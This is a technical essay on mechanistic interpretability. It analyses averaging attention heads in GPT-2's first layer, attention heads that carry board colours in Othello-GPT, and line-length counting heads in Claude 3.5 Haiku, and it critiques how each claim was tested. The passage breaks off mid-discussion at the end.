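GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. If the heads worked directly on this sum, every key would split exactly into a part for the token and a part for the position. Layer normalisation prevents this exact split because it divides the sum by its length, which depends on both the token and the position.

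Gibson's approximation first computes each earlier token's key as though the token were at the current position $n$. It then adds a correction for the difference between the token's actual position and $n$, scaled by a typical length. This works because token and position vectors are nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.15, and because the position vectors' lengths change slowly along the text. The approximation is exact at position $n$ and becomes less accurate with distance, so it suits a layer where most heads attend mainly to the latest fifty tokens.

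An attention score is now a sum of a position part and a token part, and exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

$$a_{n,i} \approx \frac{\pi_{n,i}\, c(x_i)}{D_n}, \qquad D_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_{n,j}\, c(x_j).$$

$x_i$ is the token at position $i$. The positional kernel $\pi_{n,i}$ is the softmax of the position parts alone. Its values sum to one and give the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same. The content factor $c(x_i)$ raises or lowers a token's weight depending on which token it is. For example, if three positions have kernel weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and content factors of 1, 2 and 1, the products are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.3, gives attention weights of about 15%, 46% and 38%.

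Both factors also depend on the current token, through the query, but Gibson found that the kernels change little with that token and tend to keep their shape as the current position moves along the text. The layer has three kinds of kernel. Some cover only the nearest few tokens, some decay slowly, and some are close to uniform.

Gibson checked the split by comparing the approximate attention weights with the real ones on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The total variation distance was typically about 0.05 for the six heads, so the approximation misplaces about 5% of the weight. This supports the separation of position from content, but it isn't evidence of averaging, because the approximate weights still contain every token's content factor and the correct denominator for each text. The approximation could be just as accurate for a head that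 put nearly all its weight on one token with a large content factor. The evidence for averaging is instead that the kernels are broad and the denominators are steady.

### Why the denominator stays nearly constant

If the denominator were constant, one could look up each token's contribution to the head's output in a table.

To see when this is nearly true, hold the current token fixed and treat the earlier ones as independent draws from one distribution. Independence removes the cross terms from the variance, leaving

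$$\mathrm{Var}(D_n) = \Big(\sum_{i<n} \pi_{n,i}^2\Big)\, \mathrm{Var}(c).$$

If the kernel puts weight $1/m$ on each of $m$ tokens, the sum of squares is $m \times 1/m^2 = 1/m$, so the denominator has $1/m$ of the content factor's variance. If the content factor's standard deviation is half its mean, the denominator's standard deviation is about 7% of its mean with fifty equally weighted tokens and 22% with five.

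Gibson's appendix uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that the denominator $D_n$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $\mathrm{Var}(D_n)/t^2$. In the fifty-token example, the probability of a deviation of more than 20% from the mean would be at most one in eight.

A slowly decaying kernel does even better than its nominal width suggests. If the weights shrink by a factor of $e$ every fifty tokens, their sum of squares is about 1/100, the same as for an even average over a hundred tokens. This kernel puts 63% of its weight on the latest fifty tokens and the rest further back, so "about fifty tokens" is the scale of the decay rather than a sharp window.

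The content factor matters as well as the kernel. Heads 6 and 9 have similar kernels, but an earlier version of the analysis found that head 9 attends fairly evenly, while head 6 attends more to keywords than to stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Head 6's denominator is therefore less steady than head 9's.

### Where the denominator varies

The derivation assumes that every text draws its tokens from the same distribution. In reality, the average content factor $\mu$ differs from one kind of text to another, and the variance has two parts:

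$$\mathrm{Var}(D_n) \approx \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \Big(\sum_{i<n} \pi_{n,i}^2\Big) \times \text{(average variance within a text)}.$$

A broader kernel shrinks the second part but not the first. Suppose a head has a content factor of 0.5 for stop words and 1.5 for everything else. The denominator settles near 1 in prose where half the tokens are stop words and near 1.4 in program code where 10% are, however many tokens the head averages over.

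Gibson's measurements show both effects. With "the" as the current token, each head's denominator stayed moderately stable within a single text. At the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window, the denominators for 1,000 texts clustered around a common value, but much more loosely in heads 0, 6 and 8 than in the others. Gibson attributes the spread to differences in how many stop words the texts contain. Programming texts were outliers for heads 6 and 8, and a Java program was also an outlier for head 2.

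The start of a text is another exception. The earlier version of the analysis found that the special token GPT-2 puts there has a large content factor, which weakens the contribution of real words to the six heads for the first fifty to a hundred tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, attribute this attention sink to the first position itself instead of the token there. The position vector has exceptionally high variance, so layer normalisation divides a strongly negative score by a larger number. This brings the score closer to zero and raises the attention weight. As the text grows, the scores of nearby tokens overtake that of the first position. The two explanations predict different results when the text starts with an ordinary word.

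Replacing a single head's denominator $D_n$ with a constant $D^0$ multiplies its output by $D_n/D^0$. In the code example, a constant taken from prose makes the output vector 40% too long but leaves its direction unchanged. Cosine similarity therefore can't detect the error, even though the constant denominator is the assumption that makes the tokens' contributions separate. With several heads the ratios differ, so the direction of their combined output can be wrong too.

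### From six heads to one number per token

Gibson combines the six heads into what the paper calls the contextual circuit, a formula for their joint effect on a neuron in the first MLP. It takes four approximations:

1. Replace the real attention weights with the product of kernel and content factor, divided by the denominator.
2. Compute every token's value vector as if the token stood at the current position, so that it depends only on the token. Treat the rescaling before the MLP as constant for a given current token and position.
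3. Give all six heads the same kernel, the median of their own.
4. Set the current token to "the" and the position to the middle of the window. Take each head's denominator from one calibration text with an average share of stop words, and use it for all other texts.

After the last step, only the earlier tokens can vary. The six heads' contribution to neuron $j$ becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\, g_j(x_i), \qquad g_j(t) = \sum_{h} \frac{c_h(t)}{D_h^0}\cdot\frac{u_h(t)\cdot w_j}{\lambda},$$

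where $h$ runs over the six heads, $u_h(t)$ is the value vector of token $t$ after the output matrix, $w_j$ contains the neuron's input weights, and $\lambda$ is the rescaling before the MLP. The function $g_j$ assigns each token in the vocabulary one number, and the neuron receives the weighted average of these numbers over the recent text.

This resembles a naive Bayes classifier, which classifies a text by adding up the evidence from each word separately. Suppose that for some neuron "colour" has a value of +6 and "color" −6, and each occurrence has a kernel weight of 0.02. Each "colour" then raises the neuron's input by 0.12, and each "color" lowers it by the same amount. Word order matters only through distance, so swapping two neighbouring words has almost no effect.

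Gibson used the calibration text to get six numbers, one per head. They are the only part of the formula that requires running the model on text. The weights alone aren't enough to calculate them, because the typical size of a denominator depends on which tokens usually occur.

### Neurons predicted from the weights

The first MLP has 3,072 neurons. To find those that depend most on the surrounding text, Gibson ranked the tokens for each neuron by the absolute value of $g_j$ and kept the neurons where this absolute value exceeded 5 for the twentieth token. This left a little over a hundred neurons. Using the twentieth token instead of the first excludes neurons that react to only a handful of tokens.

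Neuron 704 is the clearest example. Its highest values belong to tokens such as "UK", "London", "favour", "centre" and "behaviour", and its lowest to "favor", "color", "center", "Texas" and "GOP". It appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. The calibration text did not activate this neuron, so the prediction can't simply reflect what was in that text.

Searching for the texts that most activate neuron 704 would have been misleading. According to the earlier version of the analysis, these are mainly price lists full of pound signs, so automated methods have labelled it a currency neuron. The lists activate it strongly because a pound sign is strong evidence of British text and each list repeats it dozens of times. The token values show that the pound sign is one of many such clues.

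Other neurons that Gibson found respond to astronomy, strength training, legal language and role-playing games. Neuron 1121, from the earlier analysis, gives about +1 to tokens containing an opening parenthesis and −1 to those containing a closing one. The resulting signed average differs from the one the parenthesis classifier uses only in its scale and in giving more weight to recent parentheses.

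The fraction of selected neurons that have a clear meaning is harder to estimate. Gibson gave the top fifty tokens for each neuron to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to name the topic. Gibson told it to leave out neurons dominated by fragments and oddities, and also withheld several that encode offensive stereotypes. The published list is therefore a selection of successes. The labels also describe which tokens push a neuron up or down, but these tokens don't fully determine when it fires, because it also receives input from the current token and the other six heads.

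### From an error in the weights to an error in a neuron

The distance of 0.05 between real and approximate attention weights limits how wrong a neuron's input can be. Let $f_i = u_i \cdot w_j/\lambda$ be the amount that one head would contribute to neuron $j$ if it attended only to position $i$. For real weights $a_i$ and approximate weights $\hat a_i$,

$$\Big|\sum_i a_i f_i - \sum_i \hat a_i f_i\Big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(a, \hat a)\,\big(\max_i f_i - \min_i f_i\big),$$

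where TV is the total variation distance. This is the earlier bound on a head's output, applied to a single neuron. At worst, all the misplaced weight moves from the token with the lowest $f_i$ to the one with the highest.

For example, if a text's tokens have values between −3 and 5, a distance of 0.05 can change the neuron's input by at most $0.05 \times 8 = 0.4$ through one head. If all six heads had the same range and their errors pointed the same way, the total could reach 2.4, which might well determine whether the neuron fires. Gibson expects the real error to be much smaller, because these neurons combine evidence from many tokens and a 5% shift will rarely be from one extreme value to the other. This seems right for a page of British prose with spellings like "favour" and "centre" scattered through it, but it is less safe for a text with one very informative token among hundreds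 of neutral ones.

The bound covers only the first of the four approximations. It does not cover errors in the denominators, which can be larger. The earlier version of the analysis gave expected errors of up to 25% for the worst heads, such as 6 and 8, even in prose with an ordinary share of keywords.

### Checks against the running model

Gibson tested the whole chain by comparing its predictions with the model's activations. At each tested position, Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran the model on the altered text, and multiplied the combined output of the six heads by the neuron's input weights. Over 1,000 OpenWebText texts, the median correlation between prediction and measurement across the selected neurons was 0.9485, and the median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426.

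Correlation ignores errors of scale and constant offsets, while unexplained variance normally includes errors of scale and often includes offsets too. The median correlation of 0.9485 would leave 10% of the variance unexplained after the best linear correction, but Gibson measured a median of 14%. The two medians may come from different neurons, but the gap suggests that some of the error is systematic. Gibson reports a small bias in some neurons and has no explanation for it. On the Bible, which has an unusual density of stop words, the formula consistently underestimated the input to neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts. A wrong denominator would produce this kind of error. Calibrating on text similar to the text being studied, such as a program when studying code, should reduce it.

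The earlier version of the analysis included a harder test on the same neuron, predicting its entire input with the real current token in place and treating the other six heads as though they read only that token. The prediction followed the overall shape of the real input and was usually right about whether the neuron was active, but individual points were off by about 0.5 in either direction. These errors probably arose mainly because the prediction used denominators and content factors computed for "the" at positions that held other words. The later test avoids this problem by putting "the" into the real run as well. Its correlation of 0.95 therefore shows that the formula works when the current token is "the", but not how well it works for other tokens.

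Two other features of the test make the correlation look better than it might otherwise. First, Gibson chose neurons with large predicted contributions, and the same errors would be larger relative to the signal in neurons with smaller ones. Second, the test includes no comparison with a simpler average. Words about astronomy occur throughout a text on astronomy, so an even average over the last fifty tokens might predict neuron 508, the astronomy neuron, almost as well. According to the earlier analysis, small differences in the kernel hardly matter. That justifies giving the six heads a common kernel, but it also means that a good fit is weak evidence of the kernel's exact shape. Repeating the test with an even kernel, and again with every content factor set to one, would show how much the kernel's shape and the content factors each contribute.

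### The other six heads

Some of the layer's other heads have broad kernels but don't average. The earlier analysis sorted all twelve heads by their behaviour. Kamoda and colleagues independently split the same layer's attention scores into six terms for tokens, positions and their interactions, and tested how well each head's token term picks out common pairs. For each possible current token, they ranked the whole vocabulary by this term and checked whether tokens that often come just before that token in OpenWebText ranked high. They measured this with AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

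| Heads | Positional kernel | What they attend to | AUC for common pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Decays over about fifty tokens | Fairly even, though head 10 also favours copies of the current token | 0.73, 0.55, 0.79, 0.44, 0.40, 0.62 |
| 3, 4, 7 | Nearest five or so | Tokens that form a word or phrase with the current one | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| 1 | Decays slowly | Nearby copies of the current token | 0.40 |
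| 5 | Close to uniform | Copies of the current token anywhere | 0.29 |
| 11 | Close to uniform | Unclear | 0.81 |

Heads 3, 4 and 7 help reassemble words that the tokeniser has split. For example, when the current token is "iens", the token term in head 7 is highest for " sap", the first half of "sapiens". Because these heads attend to few tokens and their content factors vary a lot, the variance formula predicts unsteady denominators, which is what the earlier analysis found.

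In heads 1 and 5, the content factor overrides a broad kernel. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 1's token term is highest when the earlier token is identical to the current one. They also predicted attention at position 500 from the position terms alone. The prediction resembled head 7's real attention on OpenWebText, which favours the nearest tokens, but it failed for head 1 because matching tokens dominate that head's scores. Head 5 spends nearly all its attention on duplicates, although its kernel is almost uniform and, taken alone, would make it look like the best averaging head in the layer.

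The last column also complicates the grouping, because heads 0 and 6, which Gibson counts among the averaging heads, pick out common pairs better than heads 3 and 4 do. A slight preference for likely partners is enough to raise a head's AUC, and the head can still spread its attention widely. But the higher AUCs suggest that the content factors of heads 0 and 6 contain more than a general preference for rare or common words, and that they depend on the current token, which the contextual circuit fixes as "the".

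### Kernels in later layers and other models

Gibson's paper leaves later layers to future work. In those layers, keys no longer split into a known token part and a known position part, but related work on GPT-2 still estimates the kernels by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts. If the average content is the same at every position, it adds the same vector to each averaged key. The resulting constant in the scores cancels in the softmax, leaving only the effect of position. The assumption fails at the start of a text, where many heads have an attention sink, so the method leaves out the first few positions.

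The effective token count of each kernel is then $1/\sum_i \pi_i^2$, which equals $m$ for an even average over $m$ tokens. By this measure, the same three kinds of kernel recur throughout GPT-2 Small. The second layer has many broad kernels, and several of its heads seem to depend almost entirely on position, so they are closer to a fixed weighted average than the six first-layer heads are. The third and fourth layers have many local kernels.

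Three heads in the sixth layer, all known to be induction heads, also have broad kernels. An induction head needs one because the earlier occurrence it has to match could be anywhere. As with head 5, the count describes where a head could attend if all tokens were alike, so determining whether it averages requires examining its actual attention weights.

How well the method extends to other models depends on how they represent position. Some add a distance-based bias to each attention score, which makes the split into kernel and content exact, with no correction needed for layer normalisation. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head in these models could favour one token over another at some distances and reverse that preference at others, and then neither a single kernel nor a single content factor would describe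 it. Gibson took a preliminary look at the Pythia models and could not rule this out.

### Which tests the analysis includes

Gibson compares attention weights by total variation distance, and neuron inputs by correlation and unexplained variance. The paper reports cosine similarities only between token and position vectors, not between real and approximate head outputs. Gibson trains no probes and never runs the model with the approximation in place of the heads. The experiments took less than ten minutes in total on one modest GPU, so adding the missing tests would take little compute.

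The neuron comparison partly resembles probe transfer, because Gibson applies the same linear readout, a neuron's input weights, to the real outputs and to the approximation. An advantage of this readout is that the model learned it, and the rest of the model uses these directions. But the paper doesn't report how often both lead to the same prediction of whether the neuron fires. The hundred or so directions were also chosen for their strong predicted signal, and they cover only part of what the six heads write into a 768-dimensional space.

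Adler and colleagues tested a related approximation in GPT-2 Small. It keeps a weight for each pair of token types and recomputes the denominator for every text, but ignores word order. Gibson's formula instead keeps the effect of distance and holds the denominator constant. Adler and colleagues also replaced each token's value vector with its average over many texts. They used cosine similarity to compare the approximation with the real output of every head in the model, then substituted it for all the heads at once.

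| Type of text | Average cosine | Change in loss after replacement (nats) | Change in loss after shuffling the context (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 0.71 | +2.36 | +2.53 |
| Random tokens | 0.71 | −0.82 | +0.20 |
| Random tokens with a repeated passage | 0.54 | +9.19 | +7.09 |

The average cosine is the same for ordinary text and random tokens, but the replacement makes predictions much worse on ordinary text and slightly better on random tokens. Earlier random tokens don't help the model predict later ones, so it loses nothing when the heads stop processing them properly. On ordinary text, the replacement worsens predictions about as much as shuffling the words does. This is not evidence against Gibson's account of six heads in one layer, because the test replaces all 144 heads, most of which are not averaging heads and many of which depend on word order. A test of that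 account would replace only those six heads.

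## Othello-GPT: reading the board from a reconstructed attention output

A board game is better than English text for testing averaging claims because researchers know the exact state of the board after every token. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, and many of its attention heads take averages over past moves. A 2025 analysis reduced the inputs to these averages to a set of directions that describe the board, then checked whether probes still read the same colours from the result. This check resembles a probe-transfer test, but it leaves the attention weights largely untested.

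In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A disc can change colour many times but never leaves the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The input is only a list of squares, such as D3 or C5, and does not include the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

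### Mine, yours or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual-stream vector after each move. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes work almost perfectly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. With these labels, accuracy rose from 90.9% after the first layer to 99.6% after the seventh.

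These labels suit the model because it predicts moves for both players in turn, and both follow the same rules. They also mean a disc that stays black alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each move.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips, and its figures imply a floor of about 80% accuracy. A linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below that floor. One for the relative labels scored 98.6%, which covers 92% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score.

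The model also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed a square's colour in the residual stream by adding the matching probe direction at every layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, versus 2.72 without the change.

### Heads that follow one player

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own models of the same kind and found that many heads attend only to the moves of one player. They sorted the heads of an eight-layer model by their attention patterns in a sample game:

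| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player's moves | 62.5% | 75% | 100% | 99% | 87% | 87% | 22% | 27% |
| The first or latest moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 29% | 49% |
| Other | 37.5% | 25% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 13% | 49% | 24% |

Researchers call these "mine" and "yours" heads but don't all use the labels the same way. One kind attends to moves an even number of steps back from the current token, and the other to moves an odd number of steps back.

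The relative labels explain why a head would specialise like this. Suppose a disc has been black for the last ten moves. The model represents it as "mine" and "yours" at alternating positions. A head applies the same value and output matrices at every position, so an even average over all ten would cancel to zero. A head that reads only every second position gets the same label each time. If those positions are an even distance back, the label is correct for the current player and the head can copy it unchanged. If they are an odd distance back, the head's matrices can swap "mine" and "yours" by reversing the sign.

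The 2025 analysis found that these heads typically pay less attention to moves further back. Hazineh and colleagues likewise found that heads in early layers attend across the whole game, while those in later layers attend only to the nearest moves. A fixed weighted average is therefore a better description than an even average over one player's moves, which would put a weight of about $2/n$ on each. This description requires the weights to stay the same from game to game.

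### How constant the weights are

In the 2025 analysis, the variance of the attention weights over 200 games averaged 0.0007 across the heads, and the author described the weights as almost constant. A single sample game can show that a head's attention alternates, but not that its weights are the same in other games.

A variance of 0.0007 is very small compared with a copying head's. If a head put all its weight on one randomly chosen position in each game, the variance of its weights over a 59-move sequence would average about 0.03. But a variance of 0.0007 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026, which is not small compared with the weights themselves. After 20 moves, a head that attends equally to one player's ten moves gives each a weight of 0.1, so a typical fluctuation would be about a quarter of the weight. After 40 moves, each weight would be 0.05 and the fluctuation about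 half of it.

The average may also combine heads whose weights barely change from game to game with heads whose weights vary more. Reporting the total variation distance between each game's weights and the mean weights separately for each head would show how well fixed weights describe that head.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide some evidence about where the pattern comes from. They studied a smaller, six-layer Othello model and broke down the attention score between two neighbouring moves in a head that attends to the opponent. The largest contributions came from the position embeddings and from low-level features that encode which player made the move. Both depend mainly on the move's position in the sequence rather than on the square chosen, so the pattern should vary little between games.

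### Carrying a square's colour forward

The 2025 analysis proposed that these heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, a mechanism its author named the Previous Color Circuit. The attention layer recovers the colour each square had before the current move. The MLP then only has to place the new disc and flip the trapped discs.

This would help the model work around its limited depth. A transformer with eight layers cannot apply 59 moves to a board one after another, as a person could, but it can collect partly finished boards from many earlier positions at once and improve them in the next layer. Consistent with this, the analysis found that the probes in each layer read the board very accurately up to some point in the game, after which their accuracy starts to fall.

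To test the proposal on the model's parameters, the author passed the probe directions through the heads' value and output matrices and measured the cosine between the outputs and the probe directions for colour. The inputs included "this square is mine", "this square is yours" and "this move flipped this square". The cosines mostly had the predicted signs. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang had earlier found no such structure in the same kind of model. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, they wrote that the combined value and output matrix seemed to be random, "which remains a mystery". The findings may differ because a matrix whose individual entries look random can still map one board direction to another in an orderly way.

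The flip direction had the largest effect on the colour that the heads wrote. This makes sense because a flipped disc always takes the colour of the player who just moved, so knowing that a square flipped three moves ago is enough to know its colour right after that move.

A recent flip counts for more in the average than a move that left the square alone, because its value vector has a larger component in the colour direction. The attention weights can be the same in both cases. In GPT-2's first layer, by contrast, a token that has more influence on the output of a head such as head 6 gets more attention.

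### The example of square D3

In one game, a black move at position 16 flips the disc on D3 to black. At position 18, the model's early layers wrongly represent that disc as white. White then moves at position 19 and flips the disc to white.

At position 19, the probe reads D3 as yours (white) before the second attention layer and as mine (black) after it. Position 16, where the flip took place, contributes the most to this change. The MLP in the same layer then marks D3 as just flipped and now yours, which is correct. Most of the MLP's change comes from a single neuron, which seems to respond when a player places a disc further along the diagonal and traps the discs between it and C2.

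The following made-up numbers illustrate why the flip has to count for more. Count black as +1 and white as −1, and suppose the heads' combined weights fall with distance:

| Position | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Colour of D3 as the model represents it | white | white | black (flip) | black | white (mistaken) |

A plain weighted average gives −0.10, so the mistake at position 18 and the outdated colours at positions 14 and 15 outweigh the correct ones. If the flip counts three times as much, the sum is +0.30 and the result is black. The average can correct an error at the most recent position, but a head that copied only from that position could not.

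He and his colleagues traced a similar process in one game of their smaller model. To represent the squares around D3 at move 8, one head copied colours from moves 6 and 8 and another copied them from move 7. They suspect that heads also copy outdated colours, which more recent boards and flip features usually cancel, and that some of the model's illegal moves occur when this cancellation fails.

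### Probing the reconstructed output

The 2025 analysis tested the circuit on 64,000 games. It projected the residual stream onto the space spanned by the "flipped", "mine" and "yours" directions and the average residual-stream vector, discarding everything else in the stream. Probes then read each occupied square's colour from the resulting attention output and from the real one.

The two readings agreed 81.8% of the time, or 76.8% with only the flip direction. Agreement varied widely with the layer, the position in the game and whether the square was on the edge of the board, and reached 97% in some cases. The 8 layers, 59 positions and 64 squares give about 30,000 combinations, so the highest figures are weak evidence of typical agreement. The author concluded that the circuit is meaningful but only a rough approximation of what the attention layers do. The author had also forgotten to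 include a direction for newly placed discs, which may have lowered agreement.

Writing out the two readings shows what the test compares. Let $p$ be the probe direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for one square, and $P$ the projection onto the board directions. Leaving out layer normalisation and biases, the readings from the real and the reconstructed output at position $n$ are

$$r_n = \sum_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} a^h_{n,i}\; p \cdot W^h_O W^h_V\, x_i, \qquad \hat r_n = \sum_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} a^h_{n,i}\; p \cdot W^h_O W^h_V\, P x_i,$$

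where $h$ runs over the eight heads in the layer. If the weights $a^h_{n,i}$ are the same in both, the only difference is $P$, which restricts what the heads average. The agreement then measures how much of the colour signal in the attention output comes from the board directions. It would be just as high for a head that copied a single position, provided that the copied vector contained the colour in those directions.

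The author does not specify whether the weights came from the original run or from the projected vectors. The original run seems more likely, because the heads use information about position to tell the two players' moves apart, and the projection probably removes much of that information. Either way, the test did not replace the weights with fixed ones, so the 81.8% adds little to the evidence for a fixed weighted average, which is the low variance of the attention patterns.

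The missing test would swap the two roles by keeping the full vectors $x_i$ and replacing each game's weights with the average weights $\bar a^h_{n,i}$ from other games:

$$\tilde r_n = \sum_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar a^h_{n,i}\; p \cdot W^h_O W^h_V\, x_i.$$

If these readings matched the real ones, that would support the claim about the weights. Making both changes together would test the whole circuit.

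### What the probes agreed with

The score measures agreement with what the probes read from the real attention output, and that reading may be wrong about the board. The reading is still a sensible reference for testing an account of the attention layer. In the D3 example, the layer is supposed to write the colour from before the current move, so scoring it against the current board would count correct behaviour as an error.

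But the agreement doesn't show how accurate the reconstruction is. Suppose the colour read from the real output is right 90% of the time. With 81.8% agreement, the colour read from the reconstruction could be right anywhere from 71.8% to 91.8% of the time, depending on how many of the disagreements occur where the real reading is wrong.

The probes were also meant for the full residual stream, not for the attention output alone, so applying them even to the real output is a kind of transfer. A probe trained on attention outputs might recover more information from them. Without the accuracy of such a probe, and of one trained on the reconstructions, there is no ceiling to compare the 81.8% with.

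Agreement also ignores the strength of a reading. If the real output strongly indicates "mine" and the reconstruction only barely does, they still count as agreeing, although the next MLP might respond to them differently.

### Missing baselines

Since the test left out empty squares, two unrelated readings that each gave the two colours equally often would agree half the time. The true baseline is probably higher, because some squares are more often one colour than the other after a given number of moves, so a fixed guess for each square and move number could do better than 50%. The projection also keeps the average residual-stream vector, which could supply such a guess without any information about the particular game. Running the test with that vector alone would measure how much it contributes.

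The floor from *How High Is 0.6?* gives a rough baseline for how well a prediction that ignores flips does on occupied squares. Discs occupy about 53% of the board on average, so if such a prediction identifies every empty square and is right on about 80% of the board overall, it must be right on a little over 60% of the occupied squares. The 81.8% is well above that, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one measures agreement with the true board and the other agreement with a probe.

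With three directions for each square and one for the average, the projected space could have up to about 190 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. A random space of that size might also preserve some of the colour signal. The result with the flip direction alone is more impressive in this respect, because it uses at most 60 directions (corner discs can never flip) and loses only five percentage points.

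The alternative hardest to distinguish from averaging would be copying the most recent board. A move usually flips only a few discs, so most squares have the same colour now as they did two or three moves ago. For those squares, almost any weighting of recent positions gives the same reading. Scoring only the squares that flipped within the last few moves would better distinguish between weightings, because only those squares require the heads to give more weight to new colours than to old ones.

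### How much the model relies on attention

In the 2025 analysis, the author removed everything from the input to the last MLP except the residual stream after the first layer and the output of the last attention layer. Over 1,024 games, the share of illegal top predictions rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. The author did not run the model with the reconstructed attention output in place of the real one.

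So the last attention layer can deliver nearly all the information that the final MLP needs from the layers in between. It can do this without averaging over past moves, because heads can attend to the current position, where the finished board representation is already available. In the model that Hazineh and colleagues studied, about 23% of the attention heads in the last layer attended to one of the two most recent moves.

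The same analysis also shows that a good example can mislead. The neuron that flips D3 suggested that each flip might depend on a few neurons that follow simple rules, such as "a disc on this diagonal traps one opposing disc". The author assigned neurons to such rules and replaced all the others with their average activations. In most layers, this predicted flips no better than averaging every neuron. The account of the attention layers did better in its large-scale test than the account of the MLPs, although the D3 example alone would have supported both equally well.

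### Empty squares

The model can compute which squares are empty more easily because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A head only has to carry forward the fact that a move occurred, without weighing old information against new.

Nanda and colleagues tested this by passing each move's embedding through the value and output matrices of the first-layer heads. They compared the result with the probe direction for "empty" on the same square. Taking the best-matching head for each square, the average cosine was −0.862, so the heads write something close to "not empty". The probe's accuracy at separating empty from occupied squares rose from 76.8% before the first attention layer to 98.9% after it. (The first of these figures matches the agreement for the flip direction only by coincidence.)

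*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this computation through individual heads. In the first layer, head 0.2 mainly copies from one move back and head 0.3 from two moves back. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 attend to all the moves an odd number of steps back, and head 0.6 to those an even number of steps back. A separate MLP neuron for each square handles the move just made. The paper confirms the copying for moves one and two steps back, but relies on attention patterns for older moves.

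All five heads have roughly fixed weights, but heads 0.2 and 0.3 mostly copy while the other three gather information from many moves. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy how evenly those three spread their attention. After 50 moves, a head that weights one player's 25 moves evenly gives each a weight of 0.04. A head with weights between 0.02 and 0.06 would mark the same squares as occupied, if later layers can detect the smallest contributions. Colour is a better test of the weights because older positions can indicate a different colour from recent ones.

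### A head that looks for one move

Another analysis, of a smaller model trained on 6×6 Othello, found a head that records whether a square is empty without averaging. The model has eight layers, eight heads per layer and 256 dimensions, and the head, L2H5, is in the third layer. If a player has moved to D5, the head attends to that move and writes that D5 is occupied. Otherwise it attends to the first position in the game and writes that D5 is empty. The single direction for whether D5 is empty accounted for more than half of the variance in the head's output.

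The first position resembles an attention sink here, since the head attends to it when there is nothing else to attend to. Sinks usually contribute little to the output, but this position provides the answer "D5 is empty". Excluding it from the average, as is often sensible in language models, would remove half of what the head does.

It is unclear what this head adds, because earlier layers have already computed which squares are empty. The author did not remove the head to see what would change. The evidence for the account is attention patterns from a couple of games and how the head's matrices act on probe directions.

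L2H5 would nevertheless pass a test like the one that produced the 81.8% figure. If one kept its real attention weights and reduced its inputs to directions for the latest move and the first position, a probe would probably still read correctly whether D5 was empty. Fixed weights would fail because D5 is played at a different point in each game. After 20 moves, an even average would give the D5 move a weight of 0.05 instead of nearly 1.

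The larger model could still have such a head despite its low average variance. A head that put all its weight on a different random move in each game would add only about $0.03/64 \approx 0.0005$ to the average over 64 heads. The reported 0.0007 could therefore come from 63 nearly constant heads and one that searches for a particular move.

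## Heads that count characters in a line and also do other things

A head can have a good average score and still do something else at some positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has examples among the early heads that track the lengths of lines of text. Some of these heads work partly by averaging, and at least one related head also has unrelated functions.

### How an average can carry a count

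An average over past tokens can encode how many tokens it covers. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the latest newline and the tokens after it, and one coordinate of the value vector is 1 for the newline and 0 for every other token. With $n$ positions, that coordinate of the output is $1/n$, which is 0.2 for 5 positions and 0.05 for 20. (This is an illustration, not a finding about a trained model.) An MLP could then compute $n$ from this fraction. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses the same construction, with a start token instead of a newline, to prove that a transformer without positional embeddings can compute each token's position.

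The signal, $1/n$ after $n$ tokens, gets harder to read as the line grows. Going from 5 to 6 tokens lowers it by 0.033, but going from 20 to 21 lowers it by only 0.0024. The signal also depends on the number of tokens, not characters. To count characters, the head could also average the tokens' lengths. If the line contains $C$ characters so far, this average is $C/n$, and dividing it by $1/n$ gives $C$.

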